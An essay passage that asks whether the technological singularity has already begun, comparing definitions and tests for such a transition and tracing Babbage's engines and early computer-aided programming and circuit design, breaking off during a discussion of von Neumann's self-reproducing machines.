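# Whether the Singularity Is Already Underway

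## What the claim says and how a transition can be judged

The technological singularity ("the Singularity") is a period or event in which humans can no longer predict or control technological change. In most accounts machine intelligence drives the change, and most place the Singularity in the future. Some writers place it in the past or the present instead. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had recently dismissed such talk as speculation and invention, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO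 OpenAI*. A page of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton treats the idea of technology running into a singularity as a misreading of a term from physics. That objection would apply to Shalizi's date as much as to Altman's.

Very little of this disagreement is about facts. Shalizi could accept everything OpenAI claims for its models and still keep his date for the Singularity, because he uses the word to mean something else. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that most disputes about AI's long-run effects are likewise philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over history, which technical expertise cannot settle. They repeat an earlier count of at least nine overlapping theories of the Singularity. They seem right that technical expertise cannot settle which definition to choose, but once a writer has said what would count as a transition, evidence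 can bear on whether one has happened.

### Four definitions

The oldest definition comes second-hand, from a tribute to John von Neumann that his colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life, which together seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The passage does not mention thinking machines. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) and took von Neumann to mean normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

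In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

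Even if a machine can design a better one, the next design may not come sooner than the last. Much of the later debate is about this gap in the argument. Suppose each new generation takes twice as much design work as the one before, but the machines doing the work are only one and a half times as productive. Each generation then takes a third longer than the last, so the machines keep improving without an intelligence explosion.

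Vinge defined the Singularity in a paper for a NASA symposium. Technology would create entities with greater than human intelligence, progress would then become much faster, and people would have to discard their old models of the world. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he predicted has not ended. He described the essence of the Singularity as "superhumanity" in one place and as the "intellectual runaway" in another. He expected the two to arrive together, but a machine could surpass people without setting off a runaway, so anyone judging whether the Singularity has already happened needs to choose between them.

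The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines during this period. He also traces the idea to von Neumann, but he quotes Ulam's sentence without the words about the mode of human life, which shifts the emphasis from how people live to how fast their technology improves. He takes the sentence to say that progress is exponential, although Ulam reported acceleration without naming a law of growth.

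### Event or process

Vinge describes the Singularity as an event. He says it will probably come faster than any technical revolution so far and may surprise the researchers who trigger it, and he wonders what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, later. Good's intelligence explosion also has a trigger, the first ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a period, and Ulam's wording fits either reading. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found the same split across the wider literature, with some authors allowing a few hours for the transition and others several decades. He listed "event or period?" among the basic questions on which there was no consensus, along with whether the Singularity is unique or has had predecessors.

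Whether the Singularity is an event or a process affects how easily a claim that it has begun can fail. Someone who says the event has happened must point to it, whereas someone describing a process can say it has started while almost everything that made the idea remarkable is still to come. Kurzweil did roughly this in 2005, in a chapter that puts the Singularity in the future but also says that "we are now in the early stages of this transition". Altman also describes a process. In July 2026 he said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*. A process without a tipping point has no obvious start date, so his claim that it is happening now needs some other basis.

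Claims that the Singularity is not in the future come in several kinds, and they need different evidence.

- *It is over.* Shalizi holds this view, and so did the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson. Bisson, in *the singularity*, compares his mother's generation, born into a world of firelight and horses and dead in one "knit together electronically", with his own, which will die in the world it was born into. In his view the curve of change has already bent into an S and is flattening. Anyone who says this must show a levelling-off as well as a rise, and renewed acceleration would count against it.
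- *It began long ago and continues.* A writer might start the clock at Charles Babbage's calculating engines or at the first electronic computers. Kurzweil's "early stages" are a mild version, now more than twenty years old. The burden here is to show that one connected process runs from the starting date to the present, and that it differs from the ordinary history of technology.
- *It has just begun.* Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, introduces the speech by saying that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports the same belief among Silicon Valley's leaders generally. They need a difference between before and after: something true in 2026 that was not true in, say, 2020, and that is more than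 another step of the same size.

Shalizi and Clark could both be right if they mean different things by "singularity". Otherwise, they can both be right only if singularities recur.

### Four tests

Four tests for a past or present transition follow from these definitions. Most writers apply one or two of them without saying so.

| Test | A transition has occurred if... | Definitions behind it |
|---|---|---|
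| Upheaval | life has changed beyond what earlier people could recognise or predict | von Neumann's end of human affairs "as we know them"; Kurzweil's irreversible transformation |
| Growth | the rate of growth of output or technology has risen lastingly | von Neumann's accelerating progress; Kurzweil's pace of change |
| Capability | machines surpass people at general intellectual work | Good's ultraintelligent machine; Vinge's "superhumanity" |
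| Feedback | machine self-improvement has passed the runaway threshold, where each round speeds up the next without people setting the pace | Good's intelligence explosion; Vinge's "intellectual runaway" |

The upheaval test is the easiest to pass, perhaps too easy. The result depends on how far apart the two dates are and who is judging. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman remarks that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs, but much would have puzzled the same farmer in 1800 too. Unpredictability alone doesn't distinguish a singularity either, since nobody can forecast share prices or the weather a month ahead.

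The growth test at least produces a number. None of the four definitions mentions economic output, but the essay *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* explains that the economist Robin Hanson treats the Singularity as an economic phase change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. The word "lastingly" makes the test hard to apply, because a boom and a permanent shift look alike for the first few years. Even a real transition that began in 2026 could not yet have passed.

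The word "general" matters in the capability test because Good required a machine to surpass the best person alive at every intellectual activity. Kurzweil recalls that Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, but that computer surpassed people at only one activity. The test is also slightly narrower than Vinge's definition, since two of his routes to superhuman intelligence involve improving human beings and would not require a machine that outperforms people on its own.

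To pass the feedback test, the help that machines give in building new machines must make the next round come faster, and the loop must no longer wait for people. Help alone is not enough, because engineers have long used old computers to design new ones. Vinge mentions design software among the tools that had already taken over low-level drudgery by 1993.

One development can pass some of these tests and fail others. The industrial revolution, as Shalizi presents it, clearly passes the upheaval test. But it fails the capability and feedback tests, because the vast systems he describes are markets and bureaucracies, which by his own account "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

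Vinge imagined a world in which the Singularity never occurs. Hardware improves for some years and then levels off, because nobody manages to automate the design work that further improvement requires. People end up with very powerful machines and a glut of technical riches. He thought it would probably look like a golden age, and also like the end of progress. Such a world might well pass the upheaval test, but it would fail the capability and feedback tests, and also the growth test once hardware levelled off.

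The reverse mismatch is also possible. A program that was good only at improving AI software might pass the feedback test while remaining useless at law or medicine, and nobody outside the laboratory would notice any upheaval until its products were released. Or a machine might pass the capability test by outdoing people at everything, yet fail the feedback test because its successor was so hard to design that each generation took longer than the last, as in the arithmetic above.

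Eden proposed a stricter standard. In his view, every careful account of a coming Singularity combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. If all three are necessary, the nineteenth century does not qualify, because it had no superintelligence. But even the writers it covers do not all fit it neatly. Kurzweil writes that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so steep that unenhanced people will experience it as a break. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden cites as a powerful critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity.

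### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether growth can produce a break by itself depends on the kind of growth. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that doubles every 16 years grows about 4.4% a year. After t years it is 2^(t/16) times its starting size, which is 4 times after 32 years and 1,024 times after 160. It can keep doubling forever and become enormous, but it is still finite at every date.

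Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to size. If the first doubling again takes 16 years, the next takes 8, because the quantity is then twice as large and grows at twice the percentage rate. The doublings after that take 4 years, then 2, then 1, and so on. The sum 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... never exceeds 32, so infinitely many doublings fit within 32 years. After t years, the quantity is 32/(32 − t) times its starting size.

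| Years elapsed | Exponential (doubles every 16 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | no finite value |

This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil illustrates it with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The hyperbolic column is the same function with "years remaining" in place of x. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the sensible reading is that the formula stops describing the world at some point before year 32. The Institute for Advanced Study page explains that physicists likewise take an infinity in their equations as a sign that they need a new theory.

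Shortening doublings are not enough to produce such a date. Suppose the first doubling takes 16 years, the second 16/2, the third 16/3, and so on. Each is shorter than the last, but their sum has no limit. The first ten take about 47 years and the first hundred about 83, and there are always more doublings after any given year, so the quantity grows very fast but is finite at every date. This is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil claims for information technology, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

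Under ordinary exponential growth, equal portions of progress take less and less time, but progress never becomes infinite at a particular date. Kurzweil gives an example in which the rate of progress doubles every decade. He says the world would make twenty years' worth of progress (at the speed of the year 2000) in fourteen years, and the same again in only seven. Because the second interval is half the first, these equal portions could be mistaken for doublings in a hyperbolic sequence that continues with 3.5 and 1.75 years and ends around 2028. The third portion would actually take between four and five years, and more would always follow. The historian Henry Adams had a date of this sort long before Kurzweil. He started from the doubling of coal output and, as Fisher and Severini recount, by 1909 expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. A steady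 doubling of coal output cannot yield a date like that without some further assumption.

An exponential curve has no special point at which a transition starts, because every stretch of it has the same shape. If a curve doubles every 16 years, its values from year 160 onward are those from year 0 onward multiplied by 1,024, and someone living at year 160 sees the same gentle past and steep future as someone at year 0. Altman writes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is "one smooth curve". Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. That knee is an effect of how the curve is plotted. Plotted over 160 years, the curve seems to turn upward somewhere after year 110. Plotted over 320 years, it seems to turn at about year 270, and the first 160 years lie flat along the bottom,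 at no more than a thousandth of the full height. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the line is straight and has no knee.

Kurzweil's lily pad parable shows that a turning point in steady exponential growth can come from a fixed limit. A man owns a lake in which the lily pads double every few days. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish. The date of the disaster depends on the size of the lake. In a lake 128 times as large, the same pads would still cover less than 1% of the water on that day. To date a transition on a steady exponential, a writer therefore has to name a threshold, usually human performance at general intellectual work, or else show that the doubling time has changed.

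## 1820s to 1870s, Babbage's engines and the first talk of self-improving machines

One candidate for such a threshold is the Analytical Engine, the first design for a machine that could carry out any calculation its users could describe. The English mathematician Charles Babbage (1791–1871) designed it in the 1830s, after more than ten years of work on a simpler machine, the Difference Engine. He completed neither. In the same decades, a few writers began to suggest that machines might one day correct their own faults, reproduce, or rule. Anyone who dates the start of the Singularity to this period has to show that the engines, or the talk about them, began something that continued.

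### How the Difference Engine makes a table

Navigators and astronomers relied on printed tables of logarithms and similar quantities, and in Babbage's day a "computer" was a person who calculated them. The project that most impressed Babbage was an enormous set of decimal tables, which Gaspard de Prony directed in France from 1792. Bullock's *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason* recounts that de Prony divided the labour, apparently after reading Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. Five or six eminent mathematicians simplified the formulae, a second small group recast them so that only addition and subtraction remained, and about eighty mostly unskilled people did the sums. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* says these workers were hairdressers, and that their work was already organized like a machine, though they used none.

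Babbage wanted a machine to do the work of the eighty. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 illustrate his method. Subtracting each square from the next gives 3, 5, 7, 9, which are the "first differences". Subtracting each of those from the next gives 2 every time. So anyone who has one square, its difference from the previous square and the constant 2 can produce all the later squares by adding.

The Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842), describes a mechanism with three dials that computes successive squares by addition. Dial A shows a square, dial B the latest first difference and dial C the constant second difference. In each round, the mechanism adds C to B, then adds the new B to A.

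| Round | Dial C (constant) | Dial B (first difference) | Dial A (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 9 + 7 = 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 16 + 9 = 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 25 + 11 = 36 |

The machine produces the squares on dial A without multiplying. The same procedure works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of multiples of powers of x, such as x³ + 2x. If the highest power is m, the differences become constant after m rounds of subtraction, so m + 1 dials are enough. Babbage planned seven columns of wheels, so his engine could have handled powers up to the sixth.

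Logarithms are not polynomials, but over a short stretch a polynomial can match them as closely as the table requires. At the end of each stretch, someone has to work out new starting values by another method before the engine can go on. So the engine would have replaced de Prony's eighty human computers but not his mathematicians.

### The Analytical Engine

Ada Lovelace translated Menabrea's paper into English in 1843 and added notes about three times as long as the original. In them she wrote that the Difference Engine could "do nothing but add". The Analytical Engine had a much wider range. Babbage divides it into two parts in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864). The *store* held numbers on columns of wheels, a thousand numbers of fifty digits each in the version he describes there. The *mill* did arithmetic on numbers from the store and sent the results back.

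Punched cards controlled both parts. Babbage took the idea from the Jacquard loom, in which the holes in a string of pasteboard cards determine the woven pattern. An "operation card" selected one of the four arithmetic operations. Three "variable cards" went with it, two to pick the columns that supplied the numbers and one to pick the column that received the result. Because these cards described only the procedure, a mathematician could reuse the set with new numbers, as a weaver can use one set of cards with thread of any colour. The engine could also punch its results onto new cards for later use.

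When Babbage presented the engine's design in Turin in 1840, the physicist Mossotti told him that he accepted its power over algebra but couldn't see how it would choose the next step when that choice depended on a result not yet known. Babbage replied with the example of finding the root of an equation digit by digit. The procedure substitutes one power of ten after another for the unknown until the result changes sign, and nobody can say beforehand how many substitutions that will take.

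His solution used the wheels. Suppose a column shows 423 and the machine subtracts 511. The wheels cannot show a negative number, so they roll back past zero to a long row of nines ending in 912, and the carry that runs off the top of the column moves a lever. The lever can make whatever change the designer has arranged in advance, such as moving the cards on to the next set or winding them back so that the engine repeats the last set.

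Programmers now call these operations conditional branching and looping. Lovelace used them in a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each depends on the earlier ones. The procedure needed twenty-five operation cards, no matter how many of the numbers it computed.

The engine's size also did not limit the size of the problems it could handle. A number too long for one column could occupy several, although multiplying numbers with k times as many digits took about k² times as long. Given enough cards and time, the design could in principle carry out any procedure that a modern computer can.

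### What Babbage built

The first Difference Engine would have had roughly 25,000 parts and weighed over 15 tons, according to Danaylov's *Charles Babbage* (2025). Babbage quarrelled with his chief engineer, Joseph Clement, and the British government eventually stopped paying. One section did work, and according to an editor's note published with Lovelace's translation, it handled sixteen figures in three orders of differences and was used frequently for eight years with perfect accuracy. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* quotes an 1842 remark in which the prime minister, Robert Peel, suggested that a completed machine would be "worthless as far as science is concerned".

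Babbage kept redesigning the Analytical Engine for much of his life but built only a small part of it. His son Henry took up the work. In *The Analytical Engine*, a paper he read to the British Association in 1888, Henry was still "well assured that a time will come when such an engine will be completed". By 1910 he had assembled part of the mill and a printing apparatus, which produced a list of multiples of pi containing errors. This machine had no store and could not be programmed.

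In 1991 the Science Museum in London built a working Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler design of about 8,000 parts that Babbage drew up between 1846 and 1849. The builders kept to materials and tolerances available in his time. Their success is evidence against blaming Victorian metalwork for his failure, and makes the quarrels and funding problems look more important. It doesn't show that Babbage could have finished the machine at a price any government would have paid.

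Difference Engine No. 2 is an adding machine, so it doesn't settle whether the Analytical Engine would have worked. The claim that the Analytical Engine could run any procedure rests on incomplete drawings. Henry Babbage, in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889), admits that his father never wrote a full description of any of his machines. Plan 28, a project begun in 2010 to build the Analytical Engine, had still not extracted a consistent design from the drawings by 2016. Its members were unsure whether the engine could take a number from the next column along at each repetition, which Lovelace's procedure for computing Bernoulli numbers requires.

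### The case for starting here

No author seems to have argued at length that the Singularity began with Babbage, so the case for that view is a reconstruction. Manhattan Metric's *The Singularity Is Coming* (2026) includes his design in a series of inventions, each of which shortens the wait for the next, but places the Singularity in the future. Danaylov calls the Analytical Engine "a prototype for Artificial General Intelligence" because it could in theory perform any computation, but does not date the Singularity. The online essay *Singularity* mentions, without attribution, the view that the Singularity began with "the invention of the computer", but its author prefers the moment when humans learned to speak. Shalizi's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* does place the Singularity in the nineteenth century, but bases that date on industry as a whole.

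It would probably begin with de Prony. Calculation had looked like a kind of thinking, and he showed that people who did not understand the mathematics could calculate correctly by following instructions. Babbage then built a working section of a machine that followed such instructions without the people. Menabrea drew the general lesson that mathematical work has a mechanical part, which machines can take over because it follows fixed rules, and a part that needs reasoning.

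A defender of the Babbage date could say that computing has since steadily moved work from the second part into the first. This began in Babbage's lifetime, when George Boole turned much of logic into algebra and the economist Stanley Jevons designed a "logical piano" to draw conclusions from premises. If one process runs from de Prony's hairdressers to language models, it is reasonable to say that machines entered it in the 1820s.

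Generality is the better argument for the Babbage date. An improved steam pump helps only with pumping, while an improved general-purpose computer helps with every procedure anyone has written for it, including those its designers never thought of. Babbage expected his engine to multiply two fifty-digit numbers in about a minute. Modern processors are billions of times faster, but on this view that is only a difference of degree, as is everything else that has happened since someone first worked out a machine of unlimited scope. The Babbage date would then mark a change in kind, which no point on an exponential curve does.

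Calculating engines needed thousands of precisely made parts, so the project trained craftsmen and needed better tools. Those tools would make the next machine easier to build. If that happened on any scale, it would be an early form of feedback and would complete the case.

The evidence from Babbage himself is thin, though. He turned his coach-house into a forge and foundry and his stables into a workshop, and he employed skilled draughtsmen and machinists. But in his chapter on the engine he reports no improvement in anyone else's tools. He does report that the railway boom was drawing away the best draughtsmen, and that he had to raise his chief assistant's pay to a guinea a day to keep him. The men who left may have taken useful skills with them, but the railways would have trained engineers without the engine.

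### What people expected at the time

Babbage wrote in 1864 that an Analytical Engine, once it existed, would "necessarily guide the future course of the science". His next sentence makes clear that he meant people would start to ask which method of calculation allowed the machine to reach a result in the shortest time, not that machines would direct research. People would then presumably change their mathematics to suit the machine.

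Lovelace had expected much the same. In her best-known sentence on the subject, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the same passage, however, she predicted an "indirect and reciprocal influence on science itself", because mathematicians who had to rearrange their formulae for the machine would come to understand them better. This is a feedback loop of a sort, since people build the engine and the engine changes how people do mathematics. It would not pass the feedback test, because a person has to act in every cycle.

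Her denial seems right about the particular design she was describing, since someone had to prepare the cards for every procedure. It is less clear that it holds for all machines, because rules can have consequences that surprise the people who watch them operate, and Babbage had already used a machine to surprise his guests.

Babbage was responding to a dispute in geology, in which some geologists took sudden breaks in the fossil record as evidence that God had intervened. In 1837 he published an uninvited ninth volume in the Bridgewater Treatises, a series on natural theology. As a counterexample, he described a calculating engine set to produce the whole numbers in order up to 100,000 and then continue from 200,000. He wrote that well before the jump, an onlooker's belief that the series must continue in the same way would be "almost irresistible". The jump would then look like outside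 interference, although the machine had been following a single rule all along.

Babbage says in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* that this line of illustration led him to discuss miracles, which he had not planned to do. He also demonstrated the effect at his London home on the working section of the Difference Engine. Bullock considers the treatise the first published simulation model.

The demonstration shows why it is hard to date a transition. Fifty thousand regular terms are poor evidence about the next fifty thousand, and a sudden break does not necessarily mean that a new process has started. However, the demonstration is a weak answer to Lovelace, because Babbage had arranged the jump that surprised his guests.

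Alfred Marshall, later one of Britain's leading economists, found a better answer in the late 1860s. In "Ye Machine", a paper apparently written for a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a machine that followed the rules of logic and could make others like itself. Accidents would make its descendants vary slightly, and those that suited their environment would last longer, so the machines would improve by natural selection. Bullock calls this the first explicitly evolutionary algorithm. It is closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in Babbage or Lovelace, because nobody has to know in advance what the improvement will be. But the idea doesn't imply that each generation would arrive sooner than the last.

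The idea of machines that improve themselves had appeared in print twenty years earlier, in a more joking form. In 1847 R. Thornton, editor of the periodical *The Primitive Expounder*, discussed a new calculator that worked by turning a crank. He worried mainly that it would do harm in schools. He also wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might devise a plan for curing their own faults and go on to produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind".

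Events in Thornton's remark come in much the same order as in an intelligence explosion, with the machine first repairing itself and then surpassing people. But the remark is a single exclamation about a hand-cranked calculator, and Thornton did not explain how a device that multiplies could think of a plan. He also did not describe repeated rounds of self-improvement or acceleration, which make Good's argument more than a fantasy about clever machines.

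The English writer Samuel Butler took the idea further in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. It was signed Cellarius, whom The Marginalian (2022) identifies as Butler, then twenty-seven. He thought that machines were far from being able to court and marry, but that more people every day were giving their lives to tending and developing them. In a passage included in the University of Oxford's *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*, he calls it simply a question of time before machines "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

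In Samuel Butler's letter, machines improve because people improve them. He turns this seeming weakness in the argument into his main point in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel. He argues that a society that suddenly gave up steam power would not return to its earlier state, because machines had already allowed it to grow beyond what it could otherwise support. It would be like a country whose population had doubled overnight with no extra food. People must therefore choose between great suffering now and gradual replacement by "our own creatures". They still build all the machines, but they no longer control the pace because stopping would bring on that suffering.

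This bears on the feedback test, which requires that people no longer set the pace of improvement. Butler noticed that people could be involved at every step and still lose control of the pace, even if no machine designed another. But this doesn't pass the test, because he describes dependence on machines, and dependence alone does not make each round of improvement faster. Farmers depended on their ploughs for centuries without getting new ones any sooner.

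None of these writers thought the change had already happened. Butler's supremacy of the machines, Thornton's superhuman ideas and the engine that Babbage expected to guide science all lay in the future. Their writings are good evidence that the idea of self-improving machines is old, but they do little to show that the process itself began that early.

### Where the case fails

Since the Analytical Engine never ran, it cannot have made anyone's life unrecognisable or raised any growth rate. Bullock reports that Babbage used the working section of the Difference Engine to calculate how much granite expands at different temperatures, so that he could explain the sinking and rising of a ruined temple near Naples. That was useful, but it fell far short of meeting either the upheaval test or the growth test. On capability, Menabrea had already conceded that the Analytical Engine was "not a thinking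 being", and Lovelace's denial supports the same conclusion.

Babbage's designs improved over time, but he credits no engine with helping to improve them, so his account gives no evidence of feedback. In an 1835 letter he described a planned engine that would hold a hundred numbers of twenty-five digits. By 1864 he was describing a thousand numbers of fifty digits, or twenty times as many digits in all. He and his draughtsmen worked out the changes on paper. He mentions twenty or thirty plans for the mechanism that carries tens from one wheel to the next before he found the principle he wanted.

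The closest thing to self-improvement in the story of Babbage's engines is his "Mechanical Notation", a system of symbols for recording how the parts of a machine act on one another. He developed it while working on the Difference Engine and published it in 1826. He later said that without it, the investigations the Analytical Engine required would have taken more than a lifetime. Work on one machine had produced a tool that made the next one easier to design, but people used the tool, and this happened only once.

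Menabrea thought that the Difference Engine had given Babbage the idea for the Analytical Engine. Lovelace disagreed in a footnote, saying that the two inventions need not be connected. Babbage's memoir supports Menabrea, saying that the circular arrangement of the Difference Engine's axes led him to see wider possibilities. But even if the Difference Engine gave Babbage the idea, it did not design the Analytical Engine.

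The threshold is also less sharp than the case requires. Machines that followed a stored pattern were more than a century old when Babbage designed the Analytical Engine. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* describes Basile Bouchon's 1725 loom, which used punched paper tape, and Jacquard later replaced the tape with the cards that Babbage borrowed. Babbage's design added generality, but he never built a general machine. Meanwhile, the calculating machine that people bought was Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer. *Making the arithmometer count* notes that historians regularly describe it as the first commercially successful calculator. It did only the four operations of arithmetic.

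The evidence on Babbage's influence is mixed. *The Little Engines That Could've*, a study of his machines, places him outside the mainstream of invention and concludes that he was not "influential upon what followed him". That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built on Babbage's ideas in 1914, and the American engineer Vannevar Bush cited him in 1936, the year Bush began to study how to build an electronic digital computer. Howard Aiken, who built the Harvard Mark I between 1937 and 1945, praised Babbage's work.

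But Aiken did not know the Analytical Engine's layout while he was building the Mark I, which lacked conditional branching, the feature Mossotti had found hard to picture. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly learned the details of Babbage's work only after they had designed the electronic computer ENIAC. Most of Babbage's engineering therefore seems not to have reached the computer builders of the 1940s, though his name and ambition did.

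### Whether a transition can begin with a design

A defender could also reply that the transition may have begun before its effects were visible, when someone first worked out what a general computer would be, whether or not he could build it. Babbage's demonstration gives this some support. He had set the jump at 100,000 before the machine produced its first number, so an onlooker who dated the change from when it appeared would have been wrong about its origin.

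The comparison fails because a mechanism in the demonstration connected the engine's setting to the jump, whereas Babbage's drawings were linked to the first electronic computers by at most a few citations. To begin a transition, a design has to lead to what comes after it, and the people who built the computers of the 1940s had largely worked out Babbage's ideas again for themselves.

Bullock warns against connecting even the Victorians too neatly. Babbage, Jevons and Marshall had different purposes, and some of the people in this history took only a brief interest in machine intelligence or mentioned it in passing. Their work looks like steady progress toward AI largely because we know what happened later.

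Independent reinvention could still support a nineteenth-century starting date. Percy Ludgate, who published a design for an analytical engine in 1909, said he had not based it on Babbage's results. If several people arrive at the same machine separately, the general computer was perhaps bound to emerge once industrial societies needed calculation on a large scale and had learned to divide it into simple steps. This may be partly right, but it would make Babbage's work an early result of the process and move the starting date back to de Prony's tables, to Adam Smith, or to the workshops Smith described.

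## 1940s to 1960s, computers help build computers and automation is called a new era

The electronic computers of the 1940s had the generality that Babbage wanted for the Analytical Engine. By the end of the 1950s, engineers were using computers to write programs and to help design other computers, a kind of feedback that Babbage's engines never provided. Meanwhile, automation in factories and offices started a public argument in the United States about whether a new age had already begun.

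### Programs that work on programs

ENIAC, which Eckert and Mauchly completed in 1945, calculated far faster than any person, and according to the Computer History Museum, human computers lost their jobs to electronic ones. But ENIAC's operators had to plug in cables and turn switches to set up each new problem, which could take days. Engineers avoided this by storing the program in the same memory as the numbers. Von Neumann described such a design in 1945, and a small experimental machine in Manchester ran a stored program in June 1948.

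In a stored-program computer, each instruction is a number, so the machine can do arithmetic on its instructions. Suppose a thousand numbers are stored in memory cells 500 to 1,499 and a programmer wants their sum. One instruction adds the number in cell 500 to a running total. Another adds 1 to the first instruction, which now refers to cell 501. The machine repeats the pair until it reaches the last cell.

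The programmer has planned all those changes, so Lovelace's remark that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do still applies. The bigger consequence was that one program could now take another program as its input.

Grace Hopper, an American mathematician who had programmed Aiken's Harvard Mark I, put this to use. Programmers at the time kept tested pieces of program in notebooks and copied them into new programs by hand, changing the memory addresses to fit. They made mistakes both in copying and in changing the addresses. In 1952, at the company that made the UNIVAC computer, Hopper had a working program called A-0 that did both jobs. The programmer wrote a list of code numbers, each standing for a ready-made piece of program, and the quantities each piece should work on. A-0 fetched the pieces from magnetic tape, recalculated the addresses and produced a complete program.

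Hopper called A-0 a compiler. Later compilers did more, and IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, translated formulae that looked much like ordinary algebra. People still wrote the compilers, chose the problem and the method, and looked for errors afterwards.

In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT had a compiler do part of that last job. They wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp in Lisp itself, which suited the purpose because Lisp programs are lists and also work on lists. At first the compiler ran slowly, because they could run it only through an interpreter, a program that carries out another program step by step without translating it. They then gave the compiler its own text as input, and it translated itself into machine instructions that ran much faster.

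This was self-improvement, but only for one step. If Hart and Levin had given the fast version the same text again, it would have produced an exact copy of itself, because a compiler's output depends on the text it translates and the rules it follows, and neither had changed. Somebody had to think of a better rule to improve the compiler further.

### Programs that lay out circuits

Programs that help design hardware come closer to a lasting feedback loop, because each faster computer runs the design program faster. In the late 1950s manufacturers began to store the design of a new computer on magnetic tape and used existing computers to check it for mistakes, assign circuits to boards and work out the wiring. IBM did this on a large scale for the System/360, a family of computers it announced in 1964.

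In the wiring step, the computer searched for a path for each wire. In 1961 C. Y. Lee of Bell Laboratories published a method that treats a circuit board as a grid of squares. The program marks the square where a wire starts with 0, every free square next to it with 1, every unmarked free square next to those with 2, and so on until it reaches the square where the wire must end. It then traces a shortest free path by stepping back from the end square, always to a lower number. It treats the squares on that path as occupied when it routes the next wire. The method always finds a path if there is one, but an early wire can block a later one, and then a person had to resolve the conflict.

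People also decided what the new computer should do, worked out its logic, designed its circuits and ran the factory. This work limited how much each computer could speed up the design of the next. In a made-up but plausible example, a design project takes 24 months, with 4 months of checking and wiring done on the existing computer and 20 months of work done by people. A computer ten times as fast cuts the 4 months to 12 days, so the next project takes 20.4 months, a saving of 15%. All later improvements in speed together can save at most another 2%, because the human work still takes 20 months.

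The more important reason to use such programs was that computers came to contain too many connections for people to draw the wiring without mistakes. Nobody could lay out a modern processor by hand, so computers had become necessary for building computers. This resembles the dependence Butler described in *Erewhon*, and it is no stronger evidence of a runaway, because design programs may mainly have kept progress from slowing as machines became harder to design.

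### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

While engineers were building these tools, von Neumann was working on the more abstract question of whether a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. Everyday experience suggests that it can't. A machine tool seems to need both the plans for its product and the equipment to carry them out, so it should be more complicated than anything it makes. If machines built other machines in a line, each would then be simpler than the one before.

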